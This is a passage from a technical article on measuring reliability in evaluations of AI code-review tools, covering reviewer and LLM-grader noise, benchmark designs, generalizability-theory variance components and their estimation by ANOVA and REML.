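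Zhao and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, so some choices would have changed anyway, but random changes would not consistently favor the first repair. The note adds a claim about quality, so it is not a paraphrase and does not belong to a random prompt facet. In a real pull request, the author's description may contain similar claims, which would then be part of the item the grader assesses, and rerunning the grader would not reveal their influence.

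### Reviewers that find different defects

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested several versions of an AI review pipeline on eight source files, each containing one planted defect. The pipeline used two models, one looking for logic errors and the other for security problems. Kwon ran each version three times on each file, so each version had 24 chances to find a defect.

A keyword script determined whether a review had named the planted defect. The script always gives the same result for the same review, so these results contain no run-to-run noise from the grader. When Kwon derived the keywords again from the differences between the defective files and clean copies, none of the 72 results for the pipeline's three versions changed.

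One version of the pipeline had a single round of review. The other two added a second round, in which the models revised their findings either with or without seeing each other's lists. All three versions used byte-identical prompts in the first round, yet they found 14, 15 and 20 of the 24 defects in that round. The second round added 3 defects in one version and 2 in the other, fewer than the first-round difference between those two versions.

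Kwon's first-round results varied by file. The pipeline found three of the defects in all nine runs with the same prompts, and the other five in 8, 6, 5, 2 and 1 of those runs. These counts give a variance of about 0.12 between files and 0.12 between runs on the same file, so about half the variance in a single result was reviewer noise. With only eight files, this estimate is very rough.

The gap between 15 and 20 is about twice the standard deviation expected from these rates for the difference between two versions. It could be an unusual chance result, or something else may have changed between the runs. Kwon did not record the decoding settings or check that the model versions stayed the same, so the experiment can't establish how much the pipeline varies at temperature zero. The keywords for one file are also uncertain because it had no clean copy. Without that file, the totals are 14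 and 17 out of 21, a difference well within ordinary run-to-run variation.

Kwon instead used an LLM grader to judge whether each of the reviewers' claims about the code was true. In one test, the grader assessed 12 fabricated claims and 35 real ones, then assessed them again after Kwon had shuffled them and replaced labels that might have revealed the fabrications. It rejected all the fabricated claims and accepted all the real ones both times. The verdicts were much more stable than in VeeReview, but many of the fabricated claims referred to things that did not exist in the code, so few were probably borderline.

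### Three runs on one file are not three files

The same experiment shows how repeated runs can make a difference look statistically significant. With the second round but without access to each other's lists, the models found 22 of 24 defects, compared with 14 in the single-round version (p = 0.017 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions). The version with shared lists found 18 defects, and an external reviewing tool found 9 (p = 0.019). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

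Fisher's test treats the 24 results as independent, but they came from three runs on each of eight files. If a defect is easy to find, all three runs will probably find it. In 21 of the 32 combinations of a file with a version or tool, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Three runs on one file therefore provided much less information than one run on each of three files would have.

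Kwon replaced Fisher's test with a permutation test that treats the file as the independent unit. For each file, the test takes the difference between the two versions' numbers of successful runs. In the comparison of 22 successful runs with 14, the differences for the eight files were 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, totaling 8. If the two versions were equally good, each difference would have been just as likely to favor the other version. The test therefore uses all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of plus and minus signs for the eight differences.

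A total of at least 8 in either direction occurs only if all five nonzero differences have the same sign. The signs of the three zeros don't affect the total, so 16 of the 256 arrangements qualify, and p = 16/256 = 0.0625. In the comparison of 18 with 9, one file favored the external tool, and 28 arrangements have a total at least as large as the observed one, so p = 28/256, or 0.109.

Neither result now meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not show that the versions are equally good. In the first comparison, the results differed on only five files, so the p-value could not have been below 0.0625. To meet the threshold, at least six files would have had to favor the same version. More runs on the same eight files would give a more precise success rate for each file but would not show how the versions perform on other code.

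The comparison of 22 with 14 also combines two effects. The second round contributed only 2 of the 8 additional defects, and the other 6 came from the difference in the first round, where the prompts were identical. A team that saw only the final totals could easily have credited all 8 to the second round.

Run noise was a smaller part of the variance in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on code generation. Sixteen models attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3, and automatic tests graded the programs. By the median estimate, repeating the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in a single pass-or-fail result. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Nearly all the run noise comes from the model that writes the code, though the tests add a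 little because a program close to the time limit may pass once and fail the next time. The difference from Kwon's experiment may reflect the choice of problems as much as the difference between writing and reviewing code.

### Verdicts and token costs of code-review agents

A reviewer that decides whether to block a pull request can also change its decision between runs. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a commercial Codex agent with access to the whole repository reviewed seven malicious pull requests twice each. Its decision changed on two, both among the three cases where recognizing the vulnerability required comparing code with similar code elsewhere in the repository.

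On those three cases, the agent blocked the pull request in four of six runs, but none of its reviews identified the actual vulnerability. An evaluation that records only whether the agent blocked the change would count these four runs as successes. The agent could thus make the same decision twice without finding the vulnerability either time.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) estimates variance components for a different property of reviews, the number of tokens they use. CodeHealth is a maintainability score for source code. Four agents wrote review comments on each pull request, and a fifth then tried to fix the problems they raised. The researchers ran this pipeline three times on each of 27 pull requests with three models at temperature zero. The table gives the variances on a logarithmic scale and the resulting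 reliability of a single run.

| Model | Between pull requests | Between runs | Reliability of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.939 | 0.052 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.713 | 0.313 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.390 | 0.095 | 0.962 |

A typical run differed from the average for its pull request by a factor of about 1.3 with DeepSeek, 1.7 with Qwen and 1.4 with Sonnet. Sonnet's reliability was slightly higher than DeepSeek's even though its run variance was almost twice as large, because its costs differed more between pull requests. The pull requests ranged from 1 to 5,474 changed lines, and such a wide range makes high reliability easier to achieve.

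Qwen's lower reliability may partly reflect review sessions that went wrong. In the main study of 465 pull requests, the software stopped at least one Qwen review session on 103 of them, mostly because the agent was spiraling. It stopped none with the other two models on the pull requests that remained in the analysis.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not assess whether the comments were correct. A reviewer can use nearly the same number of tokens in two runs and find a serious bug in only one. The reliabilities of 0.695 to 0.962 help predict costs but are not evidence that the reviews were equally stable.

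### Separating grader noise from reviewer noise

The reruns by Klishevich and colleagues and by Dautovi and Wu measure grader noise, because a model assessed the same code again with the same prompt. Kwon's first-round results and the Codex agent's changing decisions show reviewer noise, since no LLM grader scored either. In Kwon's case, changes in the models or their settings may have added to that noise. The token costs mostly reflect variation in the reviewers, but they also include tokens used by the agent that fixed the code.

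This classification depends on what a team is evaluating. VeeReview is a grader when it scores pull requests, but if a team were comparing it with other reviewing tools, the same instability would count as reviewer noise.

When a team reruns both a reviewer and an LLM grader, the scores include noise from both. If recall falls from 1 to 0.5 on a pull request with two known defects, the reviewer may have missed a defect it found before, or the grader may have failed to recognize a comment that identified it. None of these studies reran both the reviewer and an LLM grader of its comments in a way that would separate the two sources of noise. A team can separate them by saving the comments from several review runs and grading each saved set at least twice.

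## Which sources of variance does a code-review evaluation contain, and how are they nested?

Scores vary between review runs and between grading runs, and they also depend on which repositories, pull requests, grader models and prompts a team happened to use. The place of each source in the design determines whether more data reduces its effect, and that place depends on what the team wants to compare.

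### Reviewers, pull requests or comments

Suppose several reviewers review the same pull requests, and each review gets a recall score. In this invented example, the variance is 0.01 between reviewers and 0.04 between pull requests. The residual variance of 0.03 includes both noise and differences in which pull requests each reviewer handles well.

A team choosing a reviewer averages the scores over 50 pull requests. The variance between reviewers, which is the signal, is 0.01, and the relative error variance is 0.03/50 = 0.0006, so Eρ² is 0.94. The variance of 0.04 between pull requests has no effect because a hard pull request lowers every reviewer's score.

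Another team uses the same data to find the pull requests whose defects are hardest to detect, averaging over four reviewers. The variance of 0.04 between pull requests is now the signal and the relative error variance is 0.03/4, so Eρ² is 0.84. If this team flags every pull request below a fixed recall, the variance of 0.01 between reviewers, which was the first team's entire signal, also counts as error, and Φ is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04/4) = 0.80.

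A third team wants to decide which comments to show developers, so its objects of measurement are single comments. Each comment comes from one reviewer, one pull request and one review run, so differences between reviewers, pull requests and review runs are part of the differences between comments and count as signal. Only the grading produces error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly combines a rating item and the observation being rated into one object of measurement, and treats the language model and the prompt as facets.

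### From repositories to grading runs

Most benchmarks compare reviewers. The table shows the full design for that purpose.

| Source | Letter | Place in the design | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | v | Object of measurement | One reviewer finds more defects than another |
| Repositories | h | Crossed with reviewers | One project has unusual conventions |
| Pull requests | p | Nested in repositories, crossed with reviewers | One change contains subtler defects |
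| Reference issues | i | Nested in pull requests, crossed with reviewers | One defect is easier to find than another in the same change |
| Review runs | r | Nested in each pairing of reviewer and pull request | A second run misses a defect that the first found |
| Comments | k | Nested in review runs | One comment is right and the next is wrong |
| Grader models | m | Crossed with all of the above | One grader accepts vaguer comments |
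| Prompt wordings | t | Crossed with graders if shared, nested in graders if tuned for each | One wording is stricter |
| Grading runs | e | Nested in each combination of review, grader and wording | The same review gets a different score |

Repositories belong in the design because pull requests from one project share a language, a style and a set of maintainers. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. If a reviewer suits one of those projects, its advantage affects every pull request from that project, and collecting more pull requests from the same 12 projects would not average it out.

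Reviewers and pull requests are crossed only if every reviewer receives the same pull requests. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compares review tools on two benchmarks. The offline benchmark is crossed, because every tool receives the same 50 pull requests. The online benchmark uses public GitHub activity and counts a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. Each tool's online score comes from the projects that chose to install it, so pull requests are largely nested in tools.

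Under this nesting, the variance between pull requests becomes part of the relative error, because the tools review different pull requests, some harder than others. In the online data, teams also choose their tools for reasons that may affect the scores, so each tool's pull requests are not a random sample. A larger sample would not fix this. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for nine differences, including language and the size of the change, which narrowed the gaps between tools but did not change how the tools ranked.

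Prompt wordings can also be crossed with graders or nested within them. If two graders use the same two wordings, a team can tell a strict grader from a strict wording. If engineers tune a separate pair of wordings for each grader, the team can't separate a wording's average effect from its effect on that particular grader. If each grader has only one tuned wording, the team can't separate the wording's effect from the grader's.

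A reviewer can be a combination of a language model and the software around it. Zheng and colleagues tested models on MCR-Bench both with a direct prompt and inside a review tool called PR-Agent. The tool lowered Gemini 3 Flash's F1 from 0.53 to 0.19 but left Qwen3 Max's almost unchanged, at 0.36 and 0.37. A benchmark that tests each tool with only one model can't show whether a low score comes from the tool, the model or their combination.

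### The score model

With one prompt wording, and leaving repositories aside for the moment, the score of one review is

Xᵥₚᵣₘₑ = μ + νᵥ + νₚ + νᵥₚ + νᵣ:ᵥₚ + νₘ + νᵥₘ + νₚₘ + νᵥₚₘ + νᵣₘ:ᵥₚ + νₑ:ᵥₚᵣₘ

The terms νᵥ, νₚ and νₘ are the average effects of the reviewer, the pull request and the grader. When all reviewers share the same pull requests and graders, νₚ, νₘ and νₚₘ raise or lower all their averages equally and drop out of the comparison. The other terms, apart from νᵥ itself, make up the relative error:

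σ²(δ) = σ²(vp)/nₚ + σ²(r:vp)/(nₚnᵣ) + σ²(vm)/nₘ + σ²(vpm)/(nₚnₘ) + σ²(rm:vp)/(nₚnᵣnₘ) + σ²(e:vprm)/(nₚnᵣnₘnₑ)

Here nₚ is the number of pull requests, nᵣ the number of times each reviewer reviews each one, nₘ the number of graders, and nₑ the number of times each grader scores each review.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| σ²(vp) | Reviewers do well on different pull requests |
| σ²(r:vp) | A reviewer's work on the same pull request varies between runs |
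| σ²(vm) | Graders rate some reviewers higher or lower than other graders do |
| σ²(vpm) | That disagreement varies from one pull request to another |
| σ²(rm:vp) | Graders disagree over individual reviews by the same reviewer |
| σ²(e:vprm) | A grader scores the same review differently on another run |

Five of the six terms shrink as the number of pull requests grows. The exception is σ²(vm)/nₘ, which only more graders can reduce.

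Data from the conversation study by Zhu and colleagues show how large this term can be. Their statistical model has the same structure, with questions in place of pull requests and repeated answers in place of review runs. They fitted it to one evaluated model at a time, so it has no σ²(vm), but they also published the average MT-Bench score that each of five graders gave to each of the same five models. An analysis of variance of those 25 averages gives variance components of 0.44 for evaluated models, 0.34 for grader severity and 0.33 for the interaction between models and graders.

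If one grader scores all five models, its severity cancels out of the ranking, but the interaction between grader and model does not. Eρ² is then at most 0.44/(0.44 + 0.33) = 0.57, however many questions the benchmark has. Part of the interaction comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, which rated its own answers as highly as Gemini's (8.02 for both), while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen's answers more than a point below the panel's average. Leaving Qwen out as both grader and evaluated model reduces the interaction to 0.10.

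Fixed rules can reduce a grader's influence. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a program first compares each finding's file, line numbers and type with the reference issues. This settles about 70% of cases, and a language model judges only the ambiguous ones. If the grader's severity shifts its average verdict on those cases, the overall average shifts by only 0.3 times as much, and the variance from severity is 0.09 times what it would be if the shift affected every case. The real benefit is probably smaller, because graders would have agreed on most of the clear cases anyway.

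Several shared wordings add six terms to the relative error, one for each way that wordings can interact with reviewers, their reviews and the graders:

σ²(vt)/nₜ + σ²(vmt)/(nₘnₜ) + σ²(vpt)/(nₚnₜ) + σ²(vpmt)/(nₚnₘnₜ) + σ²(rt:vp)/(nₚnᵣnₜ) + σ²(rmt:vp)/(nₚnᵣnₘnₜ)

The divisor of the grading-run term is also multiplied by nₜ, the number of wordings. The most important new term is σ²(vt)/nₜ, which is large if some wordings favor particular reviewers, for example by leading graders to score short comments higher. As with σ²(vm)/nₘ, adding pull requests does not reduce it. If each grader has its own nₜ wordings, the six terms merge into three, and σ²(vt) and σ²(vmt) become a single component divided by nₘnₜ.

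Repositories add σ²(vh)/nₕ, where nₕ is the number of repositories (12 for SWR-Bench), and three smaller terms for the interactions of the vh effect with graders and wordings. Dividing by nₕ assumes that every repository has the same number of pull requests, and an uneven split makes the effective number of repositories smaller. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, 17 of the 70 projects supply 55% of the review tasks.

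### Recall has a fixed list, precision does not

For recall, the design can be fully crossed. The benchmark sets the reference issues in advance, so the grader can check every reviewer's work against the same list and give a yes-or-no verdict on each issue. A team can then estimate how much issues differ in difficulty and whether different reviewers find different ones.

The team still has to choose how to average recall. In SWR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues report results for PR-Agent (which they call PR-Review) with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found 38% of the reference issues in pull requests that had only one, but 9% in those with five or more. Recall is 23% if all the issues are pooled and about 30% if each pull request's recall is averaged, because pooling gives more weight to pull requests with many issues, where the reviewer did worse.

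Precision is computed over the comments each review run produces, not over a fixed list, and these comments differ in number and content across reviewers and runs. Reviewer B therefore has no score on reviewer A's fourth comment. If a run produces c comments and h of them are correct, its precision is h/c, where both h and c are random.

The usual solution is to calculate one precision score for each review, which restores the crossing of reviewers and pull requests. Zhang and colleagues do this and give every pull request equal weight. If a reviewer writes one correct comment on the first pull request and nine comments on the second, three of them correct, the average precision is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67, while the pooled precision is 4/10 = 0.40. The average is higher because the single comment counts as much as the other nine together. Precision is undefined for a review without comments, and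 leaving such reviews out favors a reviewer that comments only on easy cases.

A standard technique from survey statistics avoids the missing scores. The team calculates the pooled precision P, then gives each review the score d = h − Pc. In the example, the scores are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and a review without comments scores 0. Dividing these scores by the reviewer's average number of comments puts them on the scale of precision. Every reviewer has a score for every pull request, so a variance decomposition can use the scores. The method is an approximation that works poorly when a reviewer has written few comments in total.

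An evaluation can also analyze the verdict on each comment, with comments nested in review runs. This keeps the most detail and shows how much comments within a review differ. However, it can't estimate an interaction between reviewers and comments, because each comment comes from only one reviewer. Reviews with many comments also carry more weight unless the analysis corrects for it.

A team can also keep one set of reviews fixed and have several graders score it repeatedly. Because the comments are the same for every grader, prompt wording and grading run, all three are crossed with the comments. This is the best design for studying a grader, but a team can't use it to measure how the comments would change if the reviewers ran again.

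All three approaches need an agreed list of comments. In SWR-Bench, the grader first splits the review into separate suggestions, then matches them with the reference issues. If it splits the same review into four suggestions on one run and six on the next, precision can change even if every match stays the same. Freezing the list of comments prevents this.

Benchmarks also count matches differently. SWR-Bench counts repeated comments about the same real defect as one success but counts each comment about a nonexistent defect as a separate failure, so its precision can differ from the share of comments that are correct. CodeFuse-CR-Bench uses the number of matched predictions as the numerator of both precision and recall, so repeating a correct finding could raise recall unless the software removes duplicates. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) prevents duplicate credit by matching each comment with at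 most one human comment and vice versa.

Precision also depends on which issues are on the reference list. Zhang and colleagues report that each time someone recompiled the list for the same 50 pull requests, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed. The final list omits 41 groups of concerns, each raised by at least three tools. Competent people could therefore have produced many different lists, so compiling the list is another facet, usually with a single level. *SWE-PRBench* reduces this facet's influence by having the grader label comments as confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A correct observation that no human reviewer made counts as plausible.

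Precision also depends on the share of pull requests without reference issues. These make up half of SWR-Bench, and any comment on them counts as a false positive. PR-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 17% overall but about 33% on the pull requests with reference issues. Zeng and colleagues chose the equal split, so a benchmark with a different mix would give the same reviewer a different precision.

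### Three benchmarks as measurement designs

| | SWR-Bench | CodeFuse-CR-Bench | MCR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 pull requests, 12 Python projects | 601 review tasks, 70 Python projects | 2,269 pull-request histories, five languages |
| Reviewers | Seven tools, most with several models | Seven models | Seven models and two tools |
| Review runs | One; five in a side experiment | Three, reported as an average | No repeats reported |
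| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's o3, a trained scoring model and fixed rules | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Grading runs | One | No repeats reported | No repeats reported |

All three use a crossed design in which every reviewer gets the same items, so they can compare reviewers without differences in item difficulty. None varies the wording of the grading prompt, and none reports a variance component for review runs or grading runs.

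Before the main SWR-Bench evaluation, Zeng and colleagues graded 100 reviews with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a majority vote of three Flash runs. Pro and Flash agreed closely on which reference issues the reviews had found, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. The researchers inferred that repeated runs of one grader would probably agree too, and used a single Flash run from then on.

This inference is largely sound. Suppose that, for a given issue, Pro says yes with probability a and Flash with probability b. The chance that they disagree is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The chance that two runs of the same grader disagree, averaged over the two graders, is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). The first exceeds the second by (a − b)², which is never negative. So if the runs are independent, the graders disagree with each other at least as often as they disagree with themselves on average, although one of them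 could be less stable than that average. The test covered only hits on reference issues and the classification of issue types. It did not measure whether the graders counted the same number of false comments, so the stability of precision is unknown.

Reviewer noise appears to be much larger. When the same model reviewed the pull requests five times, only 27 reference issues were hits in all five runs. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 132 of the 950 issues in a single run. Some of the variation could come from the grader, since it judged a different text each time. But if it recognized a correct finding 95% of the time, independently in each run, 77% of the issues that the reviewer always found would still count as hits in all five.

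SWR-Bench also uses only one grader, so differences between reviewers can't be separated from that grader's bias for or against particular reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reference issues before human annotators checked them, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the reviews, and both models were also among the reviewers. If Gemini graders favor reviews by Gemini models, that bias raises those reviewers' scores. MCR-Bench has a similar problem because GPT-5.2 Pro graded reviews by GPT-5.2.

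Guo and colleagues ran every reviewer in CodeFuse-CR-Bench three times, at temperature 1 for GPT-5 and 0.6 for the other models. They had the data to estimate run variance but published only the averages. The three runs also can't separate reviewer noise from grader noise unless the grader, o3, scored each review more than once.

CodeFuse-CR-Bench varies one facet that many benchmarks hold fixed, the supporting code that the reviewer sees. GPT-5 came fifth of the seven models when this code was the files that the pull request changed, and second when it was the three files that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the problem description. A ranking from one of these settings therefore can't show how the same models would perform with different context.

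MCR-Bench treats review as a sequence of rounds, on average 3.8 per task, and follows each defect from one round to the next, so rounds are another level within pull requests. It measures whether a reviewer knows that a defect is new, open or resolved, but only for the defects that this reviewer found. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80% and GPT-5.2 scored 71%, each on a different set of defects. This is the same problem as with precision, because a reviewer that finds only obvious defects may also find them easier to track.

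MCR-Bench's published F1 scores appear to be averages of per-task F1 scores. GPT-5.2's precision of 0.62 and recall of 0.56 would give an overall F1 of 0.59, but the published figure is 0.54. Programming language, a fixed facet with five levels, can also interact strongly with the reviewer. Qwen3 Max had an F1 between 0.39 and 0.42 in four languages but only 0.15 in C#. An overall average would hide this drop, which may reflect a technical failure.

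### What merges without repetition

With one grader, one wording, one review run and one grading run, the data form a table of reviewers by pull requests. Analyzing this table gives only three variance components.

| Estimated component | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | True differences between reviewers, plus the way this grader and wording favor some of them |
| Pull requests | True differences in difficulty, plus the way this grader and wording treat some pull requests more strictly |
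| Residual | Reviewers' strengths on particular pull requests, review-run noise, grading-run noise, and the grader's and wording's reactions to individual reviews |

The overall severity of the grader and wording doesn't appear in any of the three, because it moves every score equally.

The merging in the first row does the most harm because it causes error to be counted as real differences between the evaluated models. With the MT-Bench variance components, a study with one grader would on average find a variance of about 0.76 between models. About 43% of that would come from the interaction between model and grader, but the usual formula would treat the full 0.76 as real differences. Adding pull requests would reduce the residual and make this misleading estimate look more precise.

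The merged residual matters mainly to a team deciding whether to repeat the reviews or the grading. If the team repeats the reviews and grades each one once, it can separate a reviewer's stable strengths from run noise. To separate review-run noise from grading-run noise, it also has to grade the same saved review more than once.

Even a large dataset needs this repetition. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has 14,400 scores but only one per cell, so it can't separate its four-way interaction from pure error.

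### Can a few models be a random facet?

Treating graders as a random facet assumes that they represent a larger set, such as all the models a competent team might use. This assumption is hard to defend for three or four models from two or three companies. Nobody drew them at random, and models from the same company may share training data and methods, so their errors may be correlated. If the errors of two models from one company correlate at 0.5 and those of different companies are independent, four graders, two from each of two companies, provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The kappa of 0.87 in SWR-Bench measures agreement between two Google models, so it is weak evidence of how a grader from another company would have judged the same reviews.

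Treating graders as fixed avoids this problem. As with the fixed topics in the essay example, this narrows the claim and moves σ²(vm)/nₘ from the error into the signal. In the writing study by Huebner and colleagues, treating the eight rating scales as fixed instead of random raised Φ from 0.89 to 0.95 with the same marks. They warn against making that choice merely to increase reliability.

If grader error is the only error counted, Eρ² for the five MT-Bench graders is 0.87 when they are treated as random and 1.00 when they are treated as fixed. The first figure supports the claim that five other models of a similar kind would largely agree with these five on how to rank the reviewers, while the second supports only the claim that these same five would rank them the same way again.

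Zhu and colleagues take a position between the two by drawing graders at random from a fixed panel. Song and colleagues instead treat their seven language models as random raters in the comparison with humans and fix only the distinction between human and AI raters. A code-review study could similarly fix the companies and treat each company's models as random, but successive versions of one company's model are hardly interchangeable.

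Prompts can also be treated as either a random sample or a fixed set. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three prompting strategies, including a basic prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as a sample of the strategies in common use. Such strategies differ much more than paraphrases of one instruction do, so treating them as fixed is safer unless the study includes many.

A company that will keep using the same graders can treat them as fixed. A public ranking is open to being read as a claim about more than the graders used, so its publishers should count σ²(vm) as error, even though a few graders give only a rough estimate of it. Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot with a broad set of plausible graders, then leaving out each one in turn to see how the results change. In the MT-Bench data, leaving out Qwen changed the interaction by a factor of three, which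 a single coefficient would not have shown.

### A minimal design

To separate all the sources, a study needs at least two levels of each facet and a second grading of the same review. The smallest complete version has two reviewers and two repositories, with two pull requests from each repository and at least two reference issues in each pull request. Each reviewer reviews each pull request twice, producing 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 reviews. The team saves every review and settles on a fixed list of comments for each.

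Two graders from different companies then each score the 16 saved reviews twice under each of the same two wordings, which takes 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 grading runs. Each run returns a verdict on every reference issue and every comment, so studying recall and precision at that level requires no further runs.

For a score per pull request, this design separates 28 variance components. One is the variance between reviewers, 16 contribute to the relative error, and the other 11 affect all reviewers equally. If each grader has its own wordings, only 21 components can be separated.

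Two levels per facet are enough to separate the components but far too few to estimate them well. The interaction between reviewers and graders, for example, would be estimated from a single independent comparison. A useful study needs the same structure with more levels, especially of reviewers, pull requests and graders. Repeating the grading for only a random subset of reviews can save money. In another subset, the grader can split the reviews into comments again on each run, which shows how much noise the fixed lists have removed.

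## How are the variance components estimated?

The oldest method of estimating variance components needs only averages and subtraction. In this invented example, a grader scores three pull requests under two prompts, with two runs per combination.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR1 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 6.5 |
| PR2 | 4, 5 | 4, 4 | 4.25 |
| PR3 | 8, 8 | 6, 7 | 7.25 |
| Average | 6.17 | 5.83 | 6 |

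Analysis of variance divides the spread of the twelve scores into four sums of squares.

- **Pull requests:** The three averages differ from the grand mean of 6 by 0.5, −1.75 and 1.25. The squares of these differences add up to 4.875. Each average covers four scores, so the sum of squares is 4 × 4.875 = 19.5.
- **Prompts:** The two averages lie 0.167 above and below the grand mean, and each covers six scores. This gives 6 × (0.167² + 0.167²) = 0.333.
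- **Interaction:** The averages for PR1 and prompt A predict a score of 6.5 + 0.167 = 6.667 for their cell, but the cell's average is 6, a difference of −0.667. Squaring and adding the differences for all six cells, then multiplying by two runs, gives 3.167.
- **Runs within cells:** Two cells contain scores that are one point apart. Each contributes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which makes 1.0.

A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences it is based on. The expected value of a mean square is usually a weighted sum of several variance components.

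| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2 | 9.75 | σ²(r:pt) + 2σ²(pt) + 4σ²(p) | 2.042 |
| Prompts | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | σ²(r:pt) + 2σ²(pt) + 6σ²(t) | −0.208 |
| Interaction | 3.167 | 2 | 1.583 | σ²(r:pt) + 2σ²(pt) | 0.708 |
| Runs within cells | 1.0 | 6 | 0.167 | σ²(r:pt) | 0.167 |

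The components are estimated from the bottom row up. The last mean square contains only run noise, so it estimates σ²(r:pt) directly. The interaction's mean square contains the same noise plus twice the interaction component, because each cell has two runs, so σ²(pt) is (1.583 − 0.167)/2 = 0.708. The pull-request component is (9.75 − 1.583)/4 = 2.042, and the prompt component is (0.333 − 1.583)/6 = −0.208.

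The subtraction is necessary because averages still contain noise. The three pull-request averages have a variance of 2.44. Each averages over only two prompts and four runs, so noise adds an expected 0.708/2 + 0.167/4 = 0.40 to that variance. Subtracting this leaves 2.04. This approach, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the method of moments, sets observed summary statistics equal to their expected values and solves the resulting equations.

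Designs with more crossed facets need longer subtractions. For pull requests crossed with prompts t and graders m, with one score per cell, the formula in Brennan's module becomes

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pt) − MS(pm) + MS(ptm)] / (nₜnₘ)

Both subtracted mean squares contain the residual, so the formula adds it back once.

### One grader, two reliabilities

If the team will always use the same prompt, the interaction counts as signal, as it did for the fixed topics in the essay example, and the reliability of a single score is

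(2.042 + 0.708) / (2.042 + 0.708 + 0.167) = 0.94

If the team wants scores that would hold under another acceptable prompt, the interaction counts as error:

2.042 / (2.042 + 0.708 + 0.167) = 0.70

An engineer who reran only one of the prompts would never see the lower figure, because each prompt repeats its own ranking almost perfectly. Analyzed separately, prompt A has a reliability of 0.95 and prompt B has a reliability of 0.94. But the two prompts rank different pull requests first. Prompt A gives PR3 an average of 8 and PR1 an average of 6, while prompt B gives PR1 an average of 7 and PR3 an average of 6.5.

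### Negative estimates

The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a variance cannot, because it is calculated from the difference between two mean squares. With the estimates above, we would expect interaction and run noise alone to give the two prompt averages a variance of 0.708/3 + 0.167/6 = 0.26. Their actual variance is only 0.06, so the estimate for prompt variance is negative. PR3 scored higher under prompt A than under prompt B, while PR1 scored lower, and these differences largely canceled in the averages.

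A study with only two prompts will often give a negative estimate by chance. Assuming normally distributed effects and noise, about 58% of studies of this size would give a negative estimate if the prompts had no average effect, and about 38% would if σ²(t) were 0.5. The estimate of −0.208 is therefore very weak evidence that rewording the prompt leaves the average score unchanged.

The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero. NCME's slides describe this as common practice before a D study, and the Python package torch_measure does it automatically, as AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) shows. Replacing the estimate with zero keeps Φ from exceeding Eρ², which is impossible by definition. With −0.208 left in the sum, Φ for a single score would be 0.75, higher than the Eρ² of 0.70.

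Truncation raises negative estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so truncated estimates are too high on average when the true component is zero or small. A team that combines several small studies should average the original estimates, including the negative ones, and truncate only the result.

Researchers can also misreport a component after truncating it to zero. Smith and Kline (2025), in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, rework a 1953 example on the butterfat yields of 57 cows from four herds and three sires. They estimate the component for the interaction between herds and sires at −164, but their discussion attributes 30% of the variance to that interaction. The error component, 2,950, actually accounts for that 30% after the interaction is set to zero.

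A negative estimate occasionally reflects the grading procedure. According to *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013), some programs allow negative components, which amounts to fitting a different statistical model. In that model, scores from the same group can be less alike than scores from different groups. This would happen if a grader ranked three pull requests against one another in each call. Every prompt would then have an average rank of 2, and the prompt component would be negative whenever the rankings differed. The remedy in that case is to change the statistical model, because the grader did not score the pull requests independently.

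Testing whether a variance component is zero also needs an adjustment, because zero is the smallest possible value and this makes the usual likelihood-ratio test too strict. For one component, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the correct reference distribution as an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with zero and one degrees of freedom, which lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71. It also recommends checking whether including the component changes the reliability or the ranking enough to matter, which a significance test does not measure.

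### Restricted maximum likelihood

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the nonnegative variance components that make the observed differences between scores most probable. It is called "restricted" because it first removes the fixed effects, such as the overall average, which corrects ordinary maximum likelihood's tendency to underestimate variances.

REML and ANOVA give the same components when every cell has the same number of scores and no ANOVA estimate is negative, but their components differ in the example.

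| | ANOVA, truncated | REML |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2.042 | 2.146 |
| Prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.708 | 0.500 |
| Runs | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Reliability with the same prompt | 0.94 | 0.94 |
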